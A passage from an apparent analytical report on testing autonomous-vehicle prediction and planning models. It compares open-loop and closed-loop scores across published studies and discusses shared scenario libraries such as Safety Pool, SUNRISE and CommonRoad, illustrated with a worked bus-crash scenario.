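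Further training for a new city can also damage performance in the old ones. Westny and colleagues trained models on one dataset, trained them further on a second and then tested them on the first again. Performance on the first dataset tended to drop more when the two datasets differed more, although the evidence comes from only 20 pairs. Pooling old and new data should reduce this problem if the model is large enough. In UniTraj, MTR improved on Argoverse 2 when it was trained on all the datasets together, while the much smaller AutoBot became very slightly worse. A company that retrains its model for Atlanta therefore has to repeat its tests for Phoenix.

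A model can also encounter unfamiliar scenes in a familiar city. The two Waymo cars that hit a towed pickup in 2023 were in Phoenix, well within their operational design domain. Testing on unusual scenes withheld from a city the company knows well might reveal this kind of weakness, if the logs contain something similar, but withholding a whole city would not.

A company can test its forecasts when it expands. Before launching in a new city, it could publish the loss of accuracy it expects there, based on earlier tests on cities withheld from training. Once its cars had recorded enough local traffic, it could score the same model on the new logs and publish the actual loss. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures, but after several launches they could see whether its private tests had predicted the losses.

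## Whether better prediction scores mean safer driving

Testing a model on a city withheld from its training data shows how much accuracy it loses there, but not whether the loss would cause crashes. Researchers use closed-loop simulation to study how predictions affect driving.

Only a few of these studies test forecasts of other road users, which a prediction model gives to a planner. Most test models that forecast the car's own path, which the car then follows. The two tasks use similar networks and distance scores, so results on one are indirect evidence about the other.

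### How an accurate model can drive badly

Suppose a car is waiting to join a road as a van approaches. If the model predicts that the van will keep its speed, the car waits and the van drives past. If the model predicts that the van will slow down, the car pulls out and the van brakes. Either prediction can come true because the car acts on it. But if the car waited in the recording, an open-loop test counts the prediction that the van would slow down as an error.

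Small deviations also build up. Once the car drifts into a position that is rare in the logs, the model's next forecast is likely to be a little worse, which makes the car drift further.

An average error also does not measure how quickly a forecast arrives. Distance scores can even penalise safe driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often give worse scores to valid alternatives to what the human driver did, such as changing lanes a second later.

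### Eight prediction models in one simulator

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) published the first detailed study of this problem in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They chose ten prediction models, ranging from a rule that everyone keeps their current velocity to large neural networks. Eight were fast enough to run in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic on real maps.

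The researchers tested each model in 50 scenarios with each of two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, treats a forecast as certain, while DESPOT accounts for several possible outcomes. Both controlled only the car's speed along a 50 m route. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. Collisions were rare with DESPOT, so the researchers measured safety by how often the car came within a metre of another road user.

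Tran and colleagues measured each model's average error on recordings from the simulator and again while the car was driving. Error on the recordings had no reliable link with driving performance, and with the DESPOT planner, models with larger errors tended to drive better. Error measured during driving had a much stronger link with performance, with lower error going with better driving. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap, which arises because the car's actions depend on the model's predictions during driving but are already fixed in a recording. They calculate that this gap explains 77% of the mismatch with the RVO planner and 70% with DESPOT.

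Those percentages are changes in a correlation coefficient. If the researchers measured the mismatch as the distance from a perfect −1, as seems likely, the correlation between error and driving performance went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. Only the −0.77 is statistically significant, because the threshold with eight models is about ±0.71. Scoring one path instead of several accounts for another 70% of the RVO mismatch by the same method, so the percentages overlap and do not measure separate causes.

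Computation speed also mattered. The table shows driving scores with DESPOT for four of the models, in real time and with the simulator slowed thirtyfold.

| Model | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM (small neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (larger neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
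| Social KNN (looks up similar past cases) | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

When the forecasts had to be computed in real time, the crudest method led to better driving than either neural network. A robotaxi's computer may be much faster than the one in this study, but an open-loop score does not measure whether it is fast enough.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found a similar mismatch for forecasts of the car's own path in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They used nuPlan, a dataset and simulator that starts 15-second scenes from real recordings and gives a planner three scores out of 100. The open-loop score compares an eight-second forecast of the car's path with what the human driver did. For the two closed-loop scores, the planner drives the simulated car. Other road users replay their recorded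 movements in one closed-loop test, while in the other, vehicles instead follow a simple rule for keeping a safe distance.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (the distance-keeping rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and simple forecasts) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

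PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it had no information about other road users. Its only inputs were its own motion and the centre line of its route. When it drove, its errors accumulated and it could leave the road.

An open-loop score may have little to do with how a car drives. PDM-Hybrid, for example, takes PDM-Closed's path and corrects only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

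Even a crude forecast of other road users' movements still helped. PDM-Closed assumes that they all keep their speed and direction, and removing that forecast lowered its score in rule-based traffic from 92 to 86.

### The same forecasts with different planners

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of prediction models themselves. They selected 50 nuPlan scenes in which the car's path crossed or merged with another road user's. They tested three learned models, a smaller version of each, simple extrapolation and an "oracle" that knew the true future. Of the two planners, one used only the most likely path for each road user, and the other prepared contingency plans for several possible paths.

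The table gives minFDE on familiar data and the number of scenes with an at-fault collision. The last column is nuPlan's closed-loop score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of forecasts | minFDE | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 6 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 7 | 3 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.15 m | 5 | 2 | 0.836 |
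| Autobot | 1.27 m | 7 | 4 | 0.790 |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 6 | 4 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 8 | 1 | 0.850 |
| Autobot-Mini | 3.20 m | 7 | 2 | 0.805 |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.60 to 5.37 m | 9 | 2 | 0.748 |

With the contingency planner, perfect forecasts gave the best driving score and simple extrapolation the worst, so accuracy matters. But the learned models did not rank in the same order on driving score as on accuracy. MTR-Mini had the best driving score among them, although it has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a larger prediction error. This does not establish that smaller models are safer, because the difference between four collisions and one over 50 scenes could easily be due to chance.

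The choice of planner made a clearer difference. Across the six learned models, the single-path planner had 40 collisions in 300 runs and the contingency planner had 16. Some of the reduction came from caution, since the contingency planner drove about 12% slower. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in six scenes.

All other road users followed their recorded movements, so their reactions cannot explain the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that unstable forecasts are part of the reason, particularly for the Autobot models with the single-path planner. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast stability and driving performance. Neither study compared enough models to determine whether unstable forecasts help explain the mismatch.

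### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Researchers have since designed open-loop scores that check a plan for danger instead of its distance from the human path. The best known comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that gives a model sensor data up to one moment and asks for a four-second plan. It simulates the car following that plan while everyone else replays their recorded movements. Each scene's score is:

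PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Either failure reduces the whole score to zero. EP measures progress, TTC the time margin before a possible collision, and C comfort. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that are too easy, which cut the average score for driving straight at constant speed from 79% to 22%. But the model plans only once and other road users don't react to the car, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original version of NAVSIM as open-loop.

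Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, where traffic reacts to the car being tested. It has 220 routes, each about 150 m long according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight models with scores on both benchmarks.

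| Model | NAVSIM score (rank) | Bench2Drive score (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 0 |

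The squared differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is:

1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.90

If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Eight models are enough to show that the scores are related, but not how closely, since a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.99. The three weakest models also hold the same places in both rankings, which raises the correlation. Among the top five, which a developer is more likely to be choosing between, the correlation is only 0.60, which could easily occur by chance.

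Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the Bench2Drive results come from single runs, and that the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs. The eight models also use different sensors, networks and training data.

They contrast the 0.90 with a correlation of −0.36 between plain distance error and driving score across seven models, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. Neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from zero. The two comparisons also share only three models and use different rules for scoring driving, so the contrast is less direct than it looks.

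The components of the NAVSIM score are more informative about safety than the total. Progress correlated with the Bench2Drive score at 0.83, but collision avoidance at only 0.45. The models' collision-avoidance (NC) scores differed little, ranging from 97.8% to 99.5%. NAVSIM may therefore be better for predicting which model will complete its routes than which will have fewer collisions.

SafeDrive had the best NC score but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But the version of the scoring rules they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the cause is uncertain.

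Bench2Drive has faults of its own. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026) found that its standard controller can override a model's steering and steer towards the next point on the route instead. When they disabled this override on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A baseline that ignored its sensors and drove towards each route point at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6. UniAD was already last of the eight models, so its lower score would not change the ranking, but the controller may have helped some of the other seven more than others.

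A newer version of NAVSIM adds a second stage, in which the model plans again from a synthetic view that depends on its first plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the two-stage score correlates strongly with nuPlan's closed-loop score, especially among learned planners.

### Plans that were closer to the human path but crashed

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, studied VaVAM, a model that plans the car's own path from camera images. It drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets realistically enough for such a model to use. Its plans were closer to the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 m) than in episodes it completed (2.0 m).

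This result shows that a company could not use distance from the human path to pick out the dangerous episodes. It does not mean that staying close to that path causes crashes. An episode that ends early gives the car less time to drift from it, and crashes may be more common in slow, crowded scenes where all distances are smaller.

Zhang and colleagues found that plans were most dangerous in the middle. The share of planned positions that overlapped another road user rose from 1.2% at the first position to 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, then fell to 3.5% at the end. Final displacement error would not reflect this peak because it measures only the last position.

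They then smoothed each plan while keeping its end point fixed. On one set of 34 scenes, smoothing reduced VaVAM's average distance from the human path by only 3 cm but raised its driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. Smoothing moved UniAD's plans 3 cm further from the human path, but its score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

Much of VaVAM's gain was in comfort. Across all 185 test scenes, its comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 52 to 54. In AlpaSim, a second simulator whose score does not include comfort, at-fault collisions fell from 18.0% of scenes to 15.2% with the default controller. Smoother plans therefore seem to improve safety, but much less than they improve the headline score.

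### Training a model on its own mistakes

If accumulated errors are part of the problem, a model should drive better when its training includes recovering from them. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained two versions of a model that forecasts the car's own path. They trained one only on recordings and the other on both recordings and simulated driving. In the simulation, about half the surrounding road users reacted to the car, and the rest followed their recorded paths.

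The table shows how often the car collided within six seconds for different replanning frequencies. The nuScenes recordings come from cars, and the DeepScenario recordings come from a drone above a busy junction in Frankfurt.

| New plan | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, with simulation | DeepScenario, recordings only | DeepScenario, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
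| Every 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| Every 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| Every 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

When the car planned once and followed that plan, as in an open-loop test, the two versions were almost equally safe. When it planned every second, simulated training cut collisions by 27% on nuScenes and 79.5% on DeepScenario. On nuScenes, both versions were equally far from the human path, so a distance score would not have shown the improvement.

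Reactive traffic seems to account for the smaller part of the gain. On nuScenes, with a new plan every second, simulated training with replayed traffic reduced the collision rate from 2.74% to 2.24%, and adding reactive road users reduced it further to 2.00%. Most of the benefit probably came from training the model to recover from its own errors.

In the final tests, Yadav and Meisen had all other road users repeat their recorded movements, so that the results would not depend on how well simulated road users behaved. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how either version would perform among people who respond to the car.

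### Why Waymo's result can also be right

These results are compatible with Waymo's finding that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together, because Waymo changed only the scale of one design, while most of the other studies compared different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues made the same point about earlier studies.

Suppose a car's failures per thousand scenes equal 10 times its prediction model's error in metres, plus a fixed number that depends on the model's design, perhaps because some designs produce slow or unstable forecasts. Design A adds 2 failures and design B adds 9. A small version of A with an error of 1.0 m has 12 failures, and a larger version with an error of 0.6 m has 8, so improving design A's score improves the driving. A version of B with an error of 0.5 m has the best score of the three but the most failures, 14.

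Wang and colleagues write that Waymo showed the relationship does not hold across designs, but Waymo did not test that. Jeon and colleagues found a similar trend within one design, but the gains leveled off after about 20,000 training scenes for the model that imitated human drivers.

Bouzidi and colleagues compared MTR and MTR-Mini, which share a design, and found that the more accurate model drove no better. This may be a counterexample, but it covers only two model sizes and 50 scenes, while Waymo trained 84 models. Waymo's failure count and open-loop scores were also more likely to agree because both reward imitating the human driver.

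A company can therefore reasonably use open-loop scores to decide whether a larger version of its current model is worth building. When it changes the model's design or the planner, it needs a new closed-loop test.

### Simulated road users are also predictions

A closed-loop test depends on how realistically its simulated road users behave. Replayed road users move realistically until the tested car does something different from the recorded one, and then they may drive into it because they can't react. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed traffic as excessively aggressive and nuPlan's rule-based vehicles as unrealistically passive. The choice affects even the score of a human driver's recorded path, which was 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with rule-based traffic.

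Simulated road users that learn their behavior from data can act more naturally, but each is controlled by a prediction model, often trained on the same kind of logs as the model being tested. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) warns that these models encounter increasingly unfamiliar situations as the tested car moves away from the recorded path, and that researchers still do too little to evaluate how simulated vehicles react. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their own simulated road users drift or become passive over six seconds.

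Simulated tests can also miss a prediction model's mistakes when the model and the simulated traffic are based on the same data. If a company's logs contain no driver who speeds along a turn lane and then goes straight, as one did in Cruise's 2022 crash, its prediction model may fail to predict this behavior and its simulated traffic may never include it. The model would then pass many simulated left turns without being tested on this behavior. Tran and colleagues trained their prediction models on traffic from the simulator in which they later tested them, and they acknowledge that simulated road users still differ from real ones.

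An operator can check part of this against logs from its driverless cars. It could start a simulation from a recorded moment, make the simulated car do exactly what the real one did, and compare how the simulated and real road users responded. But this check covers only actions the cars have already taken, and new software may make them act differently.

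## Shared scenario libraries

A scenario library is a shared collection of traffic situations, written in a common format so that different companies can test their systems on them. A company that builds its simulated traffic from its own logs may never test its cars on behaviour missing from those logs, even though another company may already have recorded it or had a crash because of it. Supporters see scenario libraries as a way around closed data, because a company can share a dangerous situation without releasing the recording it came from.

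### From a description to a test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a bus, and the bus brakes". A logical scenario lists the quantities that can vary, called parameters, and gives a range for each, such as a gap of 5 to 20 m. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter, so a simulator can run it.

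One logical scenario can produce an unlimited number of concrete ones. So Safety Pool, a large library run from the University of Warwick in England, stores only the first two levels and lets users choose the concrete cases, according to Safety Pool's *Scenarios* (2021).

An engineer makes a test by picking values from the ranges at regular steps, at random, or with a program that searches for failures. The engineer then runs each case in a simulator or on a test track and applies a pass criterion, such as "the car touches nothing". This is a closed-loop test, although the other road users may simply follow a script.

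The most common file format for such scripts is OpenSCENARIO XML, which is free to download from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry. ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 in May. A file refers to a separate road map, lists the vehicles and pedestrians, and sets out a storyboard of events. Each event has a trigger, such as the car coming within 15 m of a bus, and an action, such as the bus braking at 3 m/s². The file can declare both numbers as parameters, so one file produces many variations. A related language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is also meant for test tracks.

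A scenario file can follow every rule of its format and still be useless as a test. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that two vehicles can drive through each other in a valid file.

### The bending bus as a logical scenario

In March 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus because the car's software relied on an estimate of the bus's front section, which it could no longer see. A functional scenario would describe the crash this way: "A car follows an articulated bus. The rear section blocks the car's view of the front section, and then the bus brakes."

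In the simple logical version below, the car and the bus travel at the same speed until the bus brakes. The values are invented and do not come from the crash.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Gap between the car and the bus | 5, 10, 15 and 20 m |
| Speed of both vehicles | 5, 8 and 11 m/s (11, 18 and 25 mph) |
| Time from losing sight of the front section to the bus braking | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 s |
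| Braking rate of the bus | 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s² |

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 concrete cases. Two more parameters with four values each, such as the curve of the road and how wet it is, would raise the number to 3,072.

Suppose a sound system reacts to the visible rear section and brakes at 6 m/s², starting half a second after the bus does. A faulty system brakes just as hard, but it relies on its estimate of the hidden front section for three seconds after that section disappears from view. It then takes another half second to react to the rear section. If the front section disappeared one second before the bus braked, the faulty system starts braking 2.5 seconds after the bus.

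Let t be this delay in seconds, a the braking rate of the bus and v the starting speed. If the car slows to the speed of the bus while the bus is still moving, the car has gained on it by

3 × a × t² / (6 − a) metres.

If the bus stops first, the car gains

v × t + v²/12 − v²/(2a) metres.

The car hits the bus if this distance is at least as long as the gap. At 11 m/s, with the bus braking at 3 m/s² and a delay of 2.5 seconds, the car gains 17.4 m, so it hits the bus if it starts 15 m behind but not if it starts 20 m behind.

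The sound system passes all 192 cases. The faulty one fails 54 of them:

| Front section disappears before braking by | Delay of the faulty system | Failures out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 28 |
| 1 s | 2.5 s | 19 |
| 2 s | 1.5 s | 7 |
| 4 s | 0.5 s | 0 |

The scenario therefore exposes the fault only if the tester chooses suitable values. If the third row of the first table had used times of 4, 5 and 6 seconds, the faulty system would have passed every test.

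A pass in all 192 cases would show that the software avoided the bus in those cases, in that simulator. It would not cover a bus that bends around a corner as it brakes. The cases might not test the fault at all if the simulator gives the software the true position of every vehicle, because the front section is then never hidden, or if the scenario describes the bus as one rigid vehicle. Such a description would lack what De Gelder and colleagues call completeness, because it would leave out something the test needs.

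Half of the 54 failures happen at a gap of 5 m, which a careful car would not choose at 25 mph. If the test started earlier and let the car set its own distance, many of those failures might disappear. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to brake would hit the bus in 28 of the 192 cases, so a tester has to decide whether a car should pass if it does no worse than that driver.

Regulations do not settle this. The UN rules on automated lane keeping require a car to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the EU rules refer to a competent and careful driver. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, ask how to turn such phrases into numbers. They describe a method in which expert assessors rate human drivers, but so far it has a proof of concept only for keeping a distance on highways.

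### Safety Pool

WMG, an engineering department at Warwick, set up the Safety Pool Scenario Database with the software company Deepen AI. Safety Pool's *Introduction* (2021) lists the World Economic Forum and a UK government centre for automated vehicles as supporters. Deepen AI's *Safety Pool Announces 100,000 Self-Driving Test Scenarios Ready For Download*, written by an investor in the company, lists the suppliers Denso and Nvidia, the self-driving company Motional and the government department Transport Canada among the founding members.

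According to Safety Pool's FAQ, the scenarios come from three kinds of source. Researchers derive some from accident databases and insurance claims, and extract others from recordings made by cars, roadside sensors and aircraft or drones. Experts write the rest by hand, often by working out how a particular system could fail. The team checks that each scenario runs in the CARLA simulator and tags it by road, weather and behaviour, so users can search for scenarios that match a car's operational design domain (ODD).

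Safety Pool opened to the public in September 2022. New members can use its public section, but they must contribute scenarios to earn the credits that unlock the restricted section. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the work at Warwick, says in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023) that organisations cannot buy access. A contributor transfers all rights in a published scenario to WMG, which makes it available to all Safety Pool users. Members can also store scenarios that nobody else can see.

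The library held more than 250,000 scenarios in August 2021 and now holds more than 270,000, according to the University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment*. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest the exchange has added far fewer scenarios than the library already had when it opened. A collaboration with a subsidiary of CATARC, a Chinese vehicle research group, was meant to add Chinese scenarios.

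James says more than 500 organisations take part, while Warwick's page says more than 150. The larger figure may count every organisation that ever enrolled, and the smaller only current members. Warwick expects UK regulators to use the library when they approve automated cars.

The companies with the most driverless experience need the exchange least. The investor's article names Waymo as the best-known example of a company that treats its scenarios as a private asset. The credit system gives such a company little reason to share them, since it would give up its rights to a scenario in return for access to others it may already have. A smaller company gains more, but it can earn credits with scenarios its engineers have invented and keep its real failures private.

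### SUNRISE and CommonRoad

Safety Pool is one of several national collections, including StreetWise in the Netherlands and ADScene in France. In 2024, *scenario.center*, by Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, introduced a public database built from real recordings. Each collection has its own structure and often its own format.

SUNRISE, a €13 million EU project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to connect such databases. Each database keeps its own scenarios and adds an interface to a shared search system, called a federation layer. A user enters the conditions in which a car will drive, receives matching scenarios from every connected database, and assigns them to simulation or a test track. *Ensuring AVs can safely navigate everything in their path*, an article from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, describes the result as an online platform with access to "a growing number"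 of external databases.

The databases are still being joined, although a trade conference programme in June 2026 called the SUNRISE framework "now fully operational" (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *SUNRISE CCAM Safety Assurance Framework* (2026)). An EU funding call for 2026 describes the databases' integration as still to come, and a successor project, SYNERGIES, is due to finish in 2027. SYNERGIES is developing measures of how well search results cover an ODD, and a record of each search so that others can repeat it. The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* lists BMW, Renault, Stellantis and Toyota's European company among the partners, but no robotaxi operator.

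CommonRoad, from the Technical University of Munich, is open to anyone and mainly for research. Each of its benchmarks combines a scenario with a model of the car and a cost function, a formula for scoring the car's path (CommonRoad's *Getting Started*). In some scenarios other road users follow fixed paths, while in others a traffic simulator makes them react to the car.

CommonRoad also runs a yearly competition for planners. Teams practise on public scenarios, but only unpublished ones count towards the final ranking. Each team submits its planner as a sealed software package, which the organisers run on their own computers. A planner solves a scenario if it reaches the goal without hitting anything or leaving the road, using only movements that a real car could make.

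*Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the winning planners from 2023 and 2024 on 360 scenarios. The 2024 planner solved 243 and the 2023 planner solved 186. But on the 131 that both solved, the 2023 planner's average penalty score was 40% to 61% lower, depending on the city, which means it drove more smoothly and kept better distances.

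Huang and colleagues blame the newer planner's simple prediction model, which assumes that other vehicles keep turning and accelerating at their current rates. Its poor forecasts may make the car too cautious. They did not test this explanation by giving the planner better forecasts, and the two planners differ in many other ways. A planner could also leave a scenario unsolved without crashing, because it had only six hours for the whole set and could run out of time. The 2024 winner was Huang's own team, from the university that runs the competition. Because CommonRoad's tools are open, others can build on the comparison, which they could not do with a test on private logs.

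### One company's failure as everyone's test

The best argument for a shared library is that companies should not each have to crash to discover the same danger. Anyone could have written the functional version of the bus scenario from Cruise's public account, and Cruise could have added the exact gap, timing and braking rate from its log. Every other company could then have tested its own software within days.

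A scenario also avoids some weaknesses of recorded data, as it contains no faces or home addresses. A tester can change one parameter at a time to find the value at which the car fails, and another laboratory can run the same 192 cases to check the result.

Repeatable results may still not be comparable between companies. Khastgir says there will be no "golden set" of scenarios for all systems, because the right set depends on a car's design and where it drives. He is probably right, since a motorway truck does not need the same tests as a city robotaxi. But this means two companies could each report a 99% pass rate on very different tests.

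### How often the scenario occurs

The faulty system failed 28% of the bus cases. This is not its crash rate behind buses, because the 192 cases are not equally common on the road. To estimate risk, Op den Camp and de Gelder add up three factors multiplied together for every scenario in the ODD:

risk = sum of (exposure × chance of a crash × severity of the crash)

Exposure is how often a car encounters the scenario, for example per 1,000 hours of driving. Suppose that in 97% of real encounters the front section disappears four seconds before the bus brakes, and that each of the other three timings occurs in 1%. If all values of the remaining parameters are equally likely, the chance of a crash in each encounter is 0.01 × (28 + 19 + 7) / 48, or about 1.1%. With 20 encounters per 1,000 hours, a car would crash about once every 4,400 hours. In a city with a tenth as many encounters, it would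 crash about once every 44,000 hours, although the library entry would be the same.

Researchers cannot use scenario counts in Safety Pool to weight scenarios by how common they are, because the library rejects any that closely resemble existing ones. If ten companies submitted nearly identical bus crashes, the library would keep only one. Rejecting near-duplicates makes sense for a collection of tests, but it removes the evidence that the problem is common.

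Researchers can estimate exposure from recorded driving. De Gelder and colleagues cite work based on 6,000 km of driving on public roads, which is enough for everyday events such as a car cutting in. A situation that occurs once every 10,000 km has a 55% chance of not appearing in that dataset. Waymo's scaling study used about 1,500 times as much driving. De Gelder and colleagues add that estimating how several parameters vary together takes far more data than estimating each alone, so researchers often assume the parameters are independent. For the bus, this assumption could be badly wrong, since drivers usually leave longer gaps at higher speeds.

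An operator could provide exposure figures without releasing its logs. For each logical scenario, it could publish the number of encounters per 1,000 hours and the distribution of each parameter. Outsiders would have to trust those figures, but they could combine them with test results they had checked themselves.

### Withheld scenarios and coverage measures

A developer who can download a test can adjust the software until it passes. In the bus example, a company could cut the three-second limit to half a second and pass all 192 cases without fixing how its software treats hidden objects. The usual remedy is to withhold some scenarios from developers, and the CommonRoad competition shows that this is practical. A regulator could do the same by keeping some of its scenarios in a private Safety Pool library.

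With the half-second limit, the car would still crash in some cases where the front section disappears just as the bus brakes. A withheld scenario with that timing would show that the company had tuned its software to the test.

Withheld scenarios become less useful as companies learn from repeated results, so the tester has to keep writing new ones. Withholding scenarios also brings back some of the secrecy of closed data, because outsiders cannot see the mix of scenarios to judge it. Unlike with closed data, though, the company being tested does not choose the mix.

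Coverage measures are meant to show how much of an ODD a set of scenarios includes. De Gelder and colleagues describe one that checks each parameter separately and ignores combinations. By that standard, four cases are enough to cover every value in the bus example:

| Gap | Speed | Front section disappears before braking by | Bus braking rate | Distance the faulty system gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
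| 20 m | 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 5.4 m |
| 15 m | 8 m/s | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 9.4 m |
| 10 m | 11 m/s | 2 s | 3 m/s² | 6.8 m |
| 5 m | 11 m/s | 4 s | 4 m/s² | 1.5 m |

The faulty system passes all four, so a company could report 100% coverage and no failures for software that fails 54 of the 192 combinations.

Other measures count how many tags from a fixed list appear in the scenarios. They can reveal obvious gaps, such as a library with no roundabouts in the rain, but someone has to think of each tag first. A library could cover the tags "bus", "city street" and "braking" without including a scenario in which the front section of a bus is hidden.

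Some researchers instead use the rate at which new recordings add new parameter values to estimate how much is missing. This works better for situations that nobody has described, but it depends on an assumed growth curve, and the estimated coverage never reaches 100% with finite data. The method also works only within the types of scenario that researchers have already defined. Those types probably did not include a pickup towed backwards at an angle before Waymo's cars hit one. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want companies to keep looking for unknown scenarios after their cars are on the road, which again depends on the operators' logs.

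### Who runs the test

Outsiders who have a scenario library still need the company's software to test how it performs on those scenarios. CommonRoad solves this by having teams submit their planners. A robotaxi company would find that harder, because its software needs data from particular cameras, lidars and maps, and a simulator would have to reproduce all of them realistically. The company may also fear that its software will leak. A regulator or an independent laboratory could leave the software with the company, run the tests on its premises using scenarios the company had not seen, and publish the results.

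Testing on a track requires the car but not its code, and real sensors actually lose their view of the front of the bus. But at ten minutes per case, the 192 bus cases would take 32 hours, and the four hours for which the Austin school district lent Waymo its buses would have been enough for only 24 cases. A tester would do better to run the full set in simulation and then repeat a few dozen cases on the track, including some that the car barely passed, to check the simulation results.
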